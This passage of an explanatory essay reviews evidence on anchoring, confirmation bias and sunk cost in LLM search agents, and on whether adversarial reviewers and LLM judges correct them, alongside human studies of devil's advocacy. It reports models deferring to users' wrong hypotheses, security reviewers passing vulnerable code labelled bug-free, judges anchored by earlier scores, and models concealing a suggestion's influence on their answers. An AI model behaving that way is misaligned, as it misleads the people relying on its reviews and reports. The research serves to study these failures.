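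The contrast between the two conditions is harder to interpret because, as Xiao and Yu warn, the two tasks were not equally difficult. In the search condition, the models could make only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. A model that opened both relevant results had one document for each name and little basis for choosing between them. The models that received all the documents had three for the right name and two for the wrong one.

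Much of the order effect may therefore come from how models break a tie. Choosing the first of two equally supported names is no less accurate on average than tossing a coin, but it lets anyone who controls the order of the results influence the answer. Declining to answer is safer, and GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials, which helps explain its small order effect. It also declined in about two-thirds of the trials with all the evidence supplied, so its low rate of wrong answers there doesn't mean it was usually right.

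Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in different ways when the misleading document came first. Opus 5 opened a document with the right name in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document with the right name in 193 trials and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them. Because the models chose what to open, these percentages don't prove what caused the errors. Still, getting GPT-5.6 Sol to open more documents would probably not have helped much.

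### A record of failed work

The second experiment concerned sunk cost, the tendency to continue something because of effort already spent on it. Xiao and Yu gave the models a fabricated record of ten searches along a route that could not lead to the answer. They then measured how often a model switched to the productive route, counting a switch if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from that route. Because a long record might itself impair a model, they also used a control record of about the same length, containing ten searches on irrelevant topics.

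Qwen3-Next switched in every trial without a record, in 87% with the irrelevant one and in 23.5% with the dead end. The total drop divides into

76.5 points = 13 (any long record) + 63.5 (the dead end itself)

Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant record. MiniMax showed no effect, and Fable 5 was not tested because its safety filters rejected the fabricated records.

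A sense of responsibility for the earlier decision, which is often part of the sunk cost effect in people, doesn't seem to explain these results. Xiao and Yu described identical work either as the model's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no reliable difference for any model. An agent that takes over another's notes may therefore be held back by a dead end about as much as the agent that wrote them.

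The models had not done the work in these records themselves. In an exploratory version, the search tool steered the models' own first five searches towards the dead end. Many stopped before they reached a normal search, but most of those that continued switched.

### A wrong hypothesis from the user

The third experiment comes closest to confirmation bias. In one example, the user asked who had written the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, said they believed it was Maren Corvane, and asked the model to check. Three later records gave this wrong name, and three contemporary firsthand records, which were better evidence, gave the right one. The models could make eight tool calls, enough to look at both sides.

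The table compares trials with the user's wrong hypothesis to trials with no hypothesis. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the right name. The middle columns give the drop in the share of trials in which the model retrieved or opened at least one such document. A negative number means the share rose.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Drop in retrieving counter-evidence (points) | Drop in opening it (points) | Wrong name given after opening it |
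|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

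The first six models lost accuracy, and the last three showed no detectable loss. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6, the results were precise enough to rule out a loss of more than five points. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5, again because it returned too many empty replies.

The GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve counter-evidence. Luna found some in 76% of trials when given no hypothesis and in 20.5% when given a wrong one. Sol had trouble finding counter-evidence but seems to have had little trouble using it, since it never gave the wrong name in the 66 trials in which it opened some.

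The likely reason is the wording of their searches. The user's wrong name appeared in 79% of Luna's searches, compared with 14% when the user suggested nobody. A keyword search for Maren Corvane mostly returns documents about that candidate, and Xiao and Yu had deliberately worded the two candidates' documents differently. As in Wason's task, the experiment was set up so that a positive test could rarely refute the hypothesis. Searching for the name is a natural way to check it, and might have turned up the rival claim if the search engine had matched meanings as well as words. Xiao and Yu say they cannot distinguish a preference for supporting evidence from mere repetition of the user's words.

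Qwen3-Next still retrieved counter-evidence in 66% of trials but opened it in only 25.5%, whereas it opened it in 58% when there was no hypothesis. This looks more like people's preference for articles that support their views, because the model was shown the titles and extracts of the counter-evidence and chose other documents.

MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 usually opened the counter-evidence but sometimes still gave the wrong name. Not all of these errors came from the user's hypothesis. When MiniMax opened counter-evidence, it gave the wrong name in 45% of trials with the hypothesis and 23% of trials without one. For GLM-5, the rates were 25% and 1%.

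A correct hypothesis from the user instead raised accuracy in all nine models, by up to 30.5 points for Luna. But the documents in these worlds were enough to settle the question, so a careful search should have reached the same answer regardless of the user's hypothesis.

### Telling models to look for counter-evidence

If a model errs because it hasn't read the evidence against its hypothesis, instructing it to do so should help. Xiao and Yu tested two such instructions on six of the models, and the user suggested the wrong hypothesis in every test. One instruction was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

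| Model | Told to seek evidence against: opened counter-evidence | Told to seek evidence against: correct answers | Told to read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Told to read both sides: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
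| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Sol regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost because of the wrong hypothesis. For Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next, the gains in accuracy closely matched the increase in how often they opened counter-evidence, which fits the diagnosis that they had not been finding or reading it.

GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening almost no additional counter-evidence. It was already opening those documents without the instruction, so the instruction probably changed how it used them. The gain was larger than the 21 points it had lost to the wrong hypothesis, so some of the improvement must have come from correcting other errors.

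MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. One possible reason is that the instruction applies to whatever answer the model currently favours, so a model that has already found the right name may look for reasons to abandon it. These worlds contained three documents that would supply such reasons. Xiao and Yu did not test this explanation and describe all the results with instructions as exploratory. Even so, the number of opposing sources an agent has read is evidently a poor measure of how well it will answer.

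### Separating confirmation bias from sycophancy

Confirmation bias could explain GPT-5.6 Luna's loss of accuracy, if the model adopted the user's hypothesis and then searched mainly for evidence that supported it. The cause could also be sycophancy, or ordinary trust in a user who may know something the model doesn't. Xiao and Yu accept that their results fit all three explanations.

The record of each stage suggests that Sol was not mainly deferring to the user, because it never agreed with the user after reading evidence to the contrary. MiniMax and GLM-5 seem more deferential, but they might equally have misjudged the documents. Deference in one setting also predicts little about deference in another. Sonnet 5 usually adopted a user's conflicting suggestion in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, where models could not search, but it lost no detectable accuracy here, where it could check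 the suggestion.

Sycophancy is a much less likely explanation for three results in which no user expressed an opinion. In the number-rule task, the model tests its own guess. Wan and colleagues measured the model's own belief before it wrote any reasoning. In the *DERELAB* puzzles, the facts that defeat a conclusion arrive as messages in the conversation, so a sycophantic model should revise too readily, but most of the models revised too little. These designs have other weaknesses, since a positive test may be sensible and a failure to revise may be conservatism.

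Xiao and Yu also included trials in which the model stated its own hypothesis before searching. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.5, and only the largest gain, for GLM-5, was statistically reliable. These results do not establish that the user's involvement caused most of the harm, because the model's hypotheses also differed from the user's in content. A model asked about a fictional author has no basis for a guess, so its own hypothesis would rarely have matched the wrong name that the documents supported.

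A better comparison would keep the same wrong name and change only its source, as in Atwell and colleagues' test for sycophancy. One version could present the name as the model's own answer from an earlier step. If the model still searched just as one-sidedly, pleasing the user could not be the reason.

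## The argument for adversarial review, and its record among people

Most of the search agents tested became more accurate when told to look for counter-evidence, but each still had to find the faults in its own hypothesis. In adversarial review, a second model looks for faults in the first model's decision or argues the opposite case. The first model, a third model or a person then decides whether to change the decision. Companies and committees have long used human critics like this, and psychologists have tested how well it works.

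### Four premises

The claim that a reviewer agent reduces anchoring and confirmation bias rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer does not share the first decider's bias.
2. The reviewer raises valid objections that the decider would otherwise miss.
3. Whoever makes the final decision responds more to valid objections than to invalid ones.
4. The gain is larger than simpler remedies would give.

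Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, if a doctor has written "migraine" in a patient's referral note, a reviewer that reads the note may lean towards migraine too. A reviewer that hasn't seen it may still fail to notice that the patient's stiff neck points to a haemorrhage. If the reviewer does mention the stiff neck, the decider may dismiss the point, or may give an irrelevant objection equal weight. Even if the review works, the hospital might have got the same result with less work by removing the note.

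### When review does more good than harm

Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and gets 70 right. Review corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and spoils 10% of the right ones, which leaves

70 + (0.40 × 30) − (0.10 × 70) = 70 + 12 − 7 = 75

right decisions. Now suppose the reviewer shares the first decider's bias and overlooks many of the same errors, so that it corrects only 15% of the wrong decisions. The result is

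70 + (0.15 × 30) − (0.10 × 70) = 70 + 4.5 − 7 = 67.5

Review now makes the system worse, even though it still corrects a larger share of the wrong decisions than it spoils of the right ones. There are simply more right decisions to spoil. Review breaks even when

correction rate / spoiling rate = right decisions / wrong decisions

For 70 right decisions out of 100, the ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3. For 90, it is 9. A reviewer that corrects 40% and spoils 10% has a ratio of 4, so it helps a weak system and harms a strong one:

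| Right before review | Break-even ratio | Right after review (40% corrected, 10% spoiled) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 65 |
| 70 | 2.3 | 75 |
| 80 | 4 | 80 |
| 90 | 9 | 85 |

The correction rate depends on how often the reviewer raises a valid objection to a wrong decision and how often the decider accepts it. For example, a 40% rate could mean the reviewer raises a valid objection to half of the wrong decisions and the decider accepts 80% of those objections. The 10% spoiling rate could mean the reviewer objects to one in five right decisions and the decider gives in half the time.

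A reviewer told to object to everything would object to all 70 right decisions. If the decider still gave in half the time, review would make 35 of them wrong, and correcting all 30 of the originally wrong decisions would not make up for that. A sensible decider would learn to discount such a reviewer, but might then discount its valid objections too.

These sums weight all errors equally. A hospital that considers missing a haemorrhage far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan could reasonably accept a reviewer that wrongly overturns several correct migraine diagnoses for each haemorrhage it catches.

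### Higher accuracy without lower bias

Review can also make a system more accurate without making it less biased. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases without an anchor and 60% with a misleading one, and review raises these figures to 88% and 68%. Accuracy improves in both conditions, but the bias effect, the difference in accuracy between them, is still 20 points.

Without the anchor, the system makes 20 errors in 100 cases, and review corrects eight of them, or 40%. With the anchor, it makes those 20 errors and 20 more. If review again corrects eight of the ordinary errors and introduces no new ones, an accuracy of 68% means it corrected none of the errors the anchor caused. Had it corrected 40% of those too, accuracy would have reached 76% and the bias effect would have fallen to 12 points.

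To show that review reduces bias, researchers have to measure outcomes with and without the anchor or planted hypothesis, and check whether the difference is smaller after review than before. Testing only the cases with the anchor or planted hypothesis isn't enough, because review might improve accuracy just as much without it.

A smaller bias effect isn't always an improvement. A reviewer that replaced every decision with a coin toss would eliminate the effect but make the decisions useless, so accuracy still matters. And if the earlier verdict is informative, as the referral note is, review should bring its effect closer to the size that information justifies, not to zero.

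### Considering the opposite

The simplest way to get an objection is to ask the decision-maker for one. Two of the researchers behind the Stanford experiment on capital punishment tested this a few years later. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people read new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair as possible.

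*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) applied the idea to anchoring. Warnings had failed to reduce the effect, even when Wilson and colleagues told people which way an anchor would distort their estimates. If the selective accessibility theory is right, thinking of facts that count against the anchor should work better.

An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He said that depended on the car's value. He told some of the experts he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. He then told half of the experts that a friend had called the price too high (or too low), and asked them for arguments against that price. Finally, he asked all the experts for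 their own estimates.

| | Average estimate after 2,800 marks | Average estimate after 5,000 marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts not asked for reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Experts asked for reasons against the price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Thinking of reasons cut the difference by two-thirds. The anchoring index, when calculated from averages instead of medians, fell from 0.47 to 0.16. This is direct evidence that the remedy reduced bias, because the experiment measured the anchor's effect with and without it.

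It is less clear that the reasons themselves weakened the anchor. The experts who had to give reasons also heard that a friend disagreed with the price, and that second opinion could have weakened the anchor on its own. Experts who listed more arguments against the high price did tend to give lower estimates, but this correlation was weak, and there was no reliable correlation for the low price.

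In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run in it. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, which the researchers described as random figures. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. Estimates moved in the direction of the arguments. But arguing either way did not reliably change the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors.

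The two experiments are compatible if arguments push an estimate in their own direction without weakening the anchor's influence. The car experts always argued against the number they had heard, so the two influences partly cancelled out. Some of the students also happened to argue against their anchor. Those who saw 80% and argued that the event would not happen gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below average, while those who saw 20% and argued that it would happen were 0.12 above. Estimates after the high anchor were therefore 0.38 standard deviations lower than after the low one in these groups, whereas without arguments they had been 0.76 higher. With only ten or so students in each group, this reversal may be chance. Still, people who argue against an anchor don't learn from this how far to move, so they can easily overcorrect.

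Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. Someone who wrongly suspects that an anchor has influenced her may consider the opposite and spoil an accurate judgement. Mistakes like this raise the rate at which review spoils accurate judgements.

They also describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson (1999), in which people compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. Before estimating that chance, some wrote down one reason why a Republican would win, some wrote one reason why not, and some gave no reason. The number had a significant effect on people who gave no reason or a reason that fitted it, but not on those who gave a reason against it.

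These results support the idea that people overlook valid objections, and that considering those objections can reduce bias. But people produced the objections themselves when asked. The fairest comparison for adversarial review is therefore a single model told to consider the opposite, because a reviewer agent that only matches that model adds computation without any further benefit.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

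A devil's advocate is a group member whose job is to criticise the plan the group prefers. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, someone develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the group debates both plans. Charles Schwenk combined the early experiments on both techniques in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the research as showing that groups perform better with either technique than when they follow an expert's advice without any conflict.

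That comparison favours the critic, because the alternative is a single recommendation that nobody questions. It also concerns the quality of decisions, which could improve because a devil's advocate spotted practical problems, even if the group stayed just as attached to the first proposal it heard.

Experiments that compare assigned critics with people who really disagree are less encouraging. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose contributions the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some conditions, another argued for high compensation, either as his true opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and his arguments were identical either way. Participants then wrote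 down their thoughts about the case, and the researchers recorded which were their own and which repeated what they had read.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison, probably this one, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their initial view. The new experiment in the paper measured how many solutions people produced and how good these were. It compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who was known to disagree with his assigned position, and one who was known to hold it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

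Some of this difference may be reasonable. A colleague's sincere disagreement is evidence in itself, because it shows that someone who considered the same case reached a different conclusion. A devil's advocate would have objected whatever he thought, so only his arguments count. That justifies changing one's mind less, but not becoming more attached to one's original view, as people in the earlier comparison apparently did. It also does not easily explain why the sincere dissenter did better than an advocate who was known to believe what he was saying.

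*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested confirmation bias in 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement prevented this one-sided search more effectively than a devil's advocate did, apparently partly because it affected how confident the groups were.

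Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. They divided the facts among the members so that nobody could identify the best candidate without information from the others. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same weaker candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members initially disagreed succeeded more often, even when none of them had preferred the best candidate at the start.

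This evidence suggests that it matters whether an adversarial reviewer really starts from a different view. Agents given a devil's advocate role resemble the assigned critics more than the sincere ones, though an objection's sincerity may not affect how a model responds to it. Disagreement was useful in the job candidate experiment because each member knew something the others did not. A reviewer agent that reads the same file as the first model has no private facts to contribute, so it can only point out what the first model overlooked.

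### Whether good arguments win

A valid objection helps only if it persuades the person who decides. Group discussion of logic problems is a good test of this, because researchers know which answer is right. The usual problem is Wason's selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7, and many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

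*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists three studies in which groups did much better than individuals. The success rate was 9% for people working alone and 70% for groups in the first study, 9% and 50% in the second, and 20% and 63% in the third. Some increase is inevitable if groups adopt the right answer whenever one member has it. In a group of five people who each have a 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 38%. The group rates in the first two studies are higher than that, so some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had found alone.

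Groups might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this by having participants solve a problem, read a short printed argument against their answer, and then decide whether to change their answer. The arguments came from earlier participants and gave no sign of how confident those participants had been.

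In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In another, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

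| Problem | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and two similar problems | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Paul, Linda and Patrick | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| The same, with randomly chosen arguments | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

In total, one opposing argument corrected 43% of the wrong answers and spoiled none of the 74 right ones. Allowing for chance, the true spoiling rate is probably below about 4%, which would make the correction rate more than 10 times as high. That would be enough to improve a system that was already right 90% of the time.

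People also responded to the argument's logic, not just its wording. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer to this version is that there is no way to tell, so the argument that had persuaded many people no longer works. Only one of 26 participants who had answered correctly changed her mind after reading the argument. People who were more confident in their wrong answers were no less likely to correct them, whereas confident language models were less responsive to arguments in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

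When groups of three to five students discussed the problem face to face, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups where at least one member had solved it alone adopted the right answer, and in five of these a single person persuaded everyone else. Three more groups solved it although no member had done so alone.

This strongly supports the premise that people respond more to valid objections, but only for problems whose answers someone can prove in a sentence or two. Confidence seems to matter more on other questions, such as numerical estimates, and sometimes even in mathematics. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Perhaps some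 people had guessed the right answer and could not defend it. Medical and financial decisions rarely allow a short proof, so a wrong but confident reviewer may do more damage there than on these logic problems.

Groups may not need to argue in order to reason well. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of the selection task with auctions in which participants competed. People learned as much from the auctions as from group discussion, and could apply what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attributed this to pooled information and feedback from gains and losses. If those are enough, an AI system might get much of the benefit of review by combining several independent answers.

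### Better scores and the same belief bias

Most of these group experiments measured only how many answers were right, which cannot show whether bias fell. Massolo and colleagues measured both accuracy and belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In one of their arguments, no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the first two statements could both be true even if every writer were a famous woman.

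They gave eight such arguments to 239 Argentinian students, half of whom worked alone and half in groups of three to five. Groups averaged 6.07 correct answers out of eight and individuals 5.70. Converting the scores for each type into the number of arguments students accepted as valid, out of two, gives a less favourable picture:

| Type of argument | Accepted by individuals | Accepted by groups |
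|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Individuals accepted 1.17 more believable arguments than unbelievable ones, and groups accepted 1.34 more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Discussion made the students more accurate but showed no sign of reducing their belief bias. Groups were more willing than individuals to accept arguments, which helped with valid ones but made them worse at rejecting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If everyone in a group finds a conclusion plausible, nobody has much reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

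The improvement in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because each group gave one set of answers but the analysis counted its members as separate participants. As a result, 120 students in perhaps 30 groups appear as 120 independent results. In a second study, 115 students answered alone, then in groups, and then alone again. Groups again scored highest, and belief bias did not change significantly.

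## Whether a reviewer inherits the bias it is meant to catch

A reviewer agent is unlikely to correct a biased decision if the reviewer has the same bias. It can acquire the bias by seeing the earlier verdict that influenced the first model. It can also make the same mistake without seeing that verdict, because the two models learned from similar data by similar methods. Hiding the verdict would help only in the first case.

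### Judges that see an earlier score

Some companies use LLM judges to score drafts and send weak ones back for revision. When a judge scores the next draft, its earlier score may still be in its context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that score affects the new one. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptable.

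The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria. In the second, they also told the judge that the answer was a revision. In the third, they told it this and added an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. They used only failing scores because accepted answers would not normally come back for another review. The answers never changed. The judges returned 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 attempts.

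The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Average change in score | Change in share of answers accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

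The drop in score was statistically reliable for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, though for Llama-3.3-70B it was too small to matter much. The drop was smallest on code review, averaging 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 on the other tasks.

Some of the drop may be reasonable. The judges did not know the prior scores were random, and a failing score for an earlier draft is some evidence about the writer, though only weak evidence about the revised draft. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the third condition added an attempt number and changed the prompt's layout.

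A better test for anchoring is whether a higher prior score leads to a higher new score. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined this closely for only a few combinations of judge and task, with mixed results. On one piece of creative writing, the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% when it saw a prior score, and whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to being told that an earlier version had failed, not to the number itself. On one summary, however, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, an anchoring index of about 0.27.

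They used the same summary to test two instructions. Without either, the prior-score information lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43. Telling it to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. With a warning to disregard prior scores and revision information, the drop was 0.46, but the size of the prior score no longer made any difference. The warning apparently stopped GPT-4.1 from using the number, but not from scoring revised work more harshly.

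These results come from one answer for each of 20 tasks. The large number of calls makes the averages for those answers precise, but it does little to show how the judges would treat other answers.

### Earlier labels and human-checked decisions

The 20 answers had no known correct scores, so Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had put each case into one of three categories. A small Llama model had classified 219 of the cases correctly and 222 incorrectly, and GPT-4.1 then reviewed its decisions.

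GPT-4.1 found the right category for 21.6% of the 222 errors when it could not see the earlier label, and for 23.0% when it was told only that this was a revision. Showing it the wrong label and the other information about the earlier attempt roughly halved the rate, to 11.3%.

For the 219 correct decisions, the researchers planted a wrong label to see whether it would create new errors. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these cases correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong label in 17 of them (10.2%) when it was shown. The researchers repeated both tests with the step-by-step instruction and the warning.

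| Instruction | Errors corrected, no label shown | Errors corrected, original wrong label shown | Right decisions kept, no label shown | Right decisions kept, wrong label planted | Switched from right answer to planted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

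Instructing GPT-4.1 to reason step by step made it correct more errors, whether or not it saw the label, but did not reduce the bias from seeing the label. Seeing the label lowered the correction rate by 14 percentage points with the instruction and by 10 without it. The instruction also led GPT-4.1 to change more correct decisions to wrong ones.

The warning worked better, and with it the planted labels caused no overall loss of accuracy. But the original wrong labels still lowered the correction rate by seven points, possibly because they were more tempting. Another model had chosen those labels, whereas the researchers picked the planted ones at random from the two wrong categories.

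The experiment doesn't show that hiding labels would make the whole system more accurate. In normal use, the reviewer would see a correct label on the 219 correct decisions, which would probably help it keep them. Hiding the labels also didn't make GPT-4.1 a useful reviewer. If its answers had replaced the Llama model's, it would have corrected 48 errors but kept only 167 of the 219 correct decisions, for a total of 215 out of 441, four fewer than before the review. With step-by-step reasoning, the total would have been 231.

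### Reviewing code that someone has called safe

A security reviewer decides whether code contains a weakness that an attacker could use. It can catch more unsafe code by getting better at telling it from safe code, or just by raising alarms more readily, which also produces more false alarms. An earlier verdict seems mainly to affect how readily the reviewer raises an alarm.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same code with an earlier analysis that called it either safe or vulnerable. The paper reports an average susceptibility of 23.5%, based on how much detections and false alarms changed between the two verdicts. Most models raised fewer alarms after "safe" and more after "vulnerable", though some did the reverse. Detections and false alarms changed by nearly the same amount, so the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed.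 Models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often could not identify the weakness. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have hurt the models' reasoning.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a plain statement about the code instead of an earlier analysis. Six models were given 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed such vulnerabilities. The prompt was either neutral or included a suggestion or a firm statement that the code did or did not have bugs. The table compares the neutral prompt with the firm statement that the code did not have the relevant type of vulnerability.

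| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, called bug-free | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, called bug-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
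| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

All six models flagged fewer vulnerable files when the prompt called the code bug-free, though for Claude Opus 4.5 the difference could be due to chance. Merely suggesting that the code was secure lowered the share of vulnerable files flagged by less than two percentage points for four of the models, but by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a separate part of the study, misleading descriptions led real review tools to approve unsafe changes.

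Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of both the vulnerable and the repaired files, so its flags gave almost no information about which files were vulnerable. Calling the code bug-free cut both rates to almost zero. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same statement widened the gap between the two rates from 2 percentage points to 21. The model flagged fewer files, but its flags were more informative.

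The gap is only a rough measure of skill, since a repaired file may contain some other real defect. A model can also flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. When Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the models' explanations under the neutral prompt, between 46% and 71% of the flags on vulnerable files pointed to a problem other than the known vulnerability.

A reviewer that cannot tell safe code from unsafe code may reasonably rely on the prompt, because it has no better information. But its approval then only repeats the earlier verdict, and anyone who counts the two as independent makes the same mistake as the system that counted the migraine note twice.

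### Telling a reviewer how many errors to find

A prompt can also tell a reviewer how many faults to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two and another understated it by two, so the stated numbers always differed by four.

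The two GPT models and two Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors after the higher number, which gives an index of 0.82 to 0.94. They usually repeated the higher number exactly. The two Gemini models changed their counts by only about 0.2 and 0.1, but they reported too few errors regardless of the prompt, so they were not necessarily better reviewers.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first reported a single valid correction. When the prompt said there were six errors, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones. In a second test with 83 passages, telling the models the true number of errors raised their score for reporting the right number by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

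Yang points out that this may be obedience rather than anchoring. The prompt "this text has exactly six errors" is a claim by the user and close to an instruction. Either way, someone who relies on the review may get a fault count that reflects the number the reviewer was told to expect.

Asking a reviewer what influenced it is unlikely to reveal whether it inherited the bias. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports on eleven leading models that answered questions after a user suggested an answer. Nine of the eleven disclosed the suggestion's influence in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

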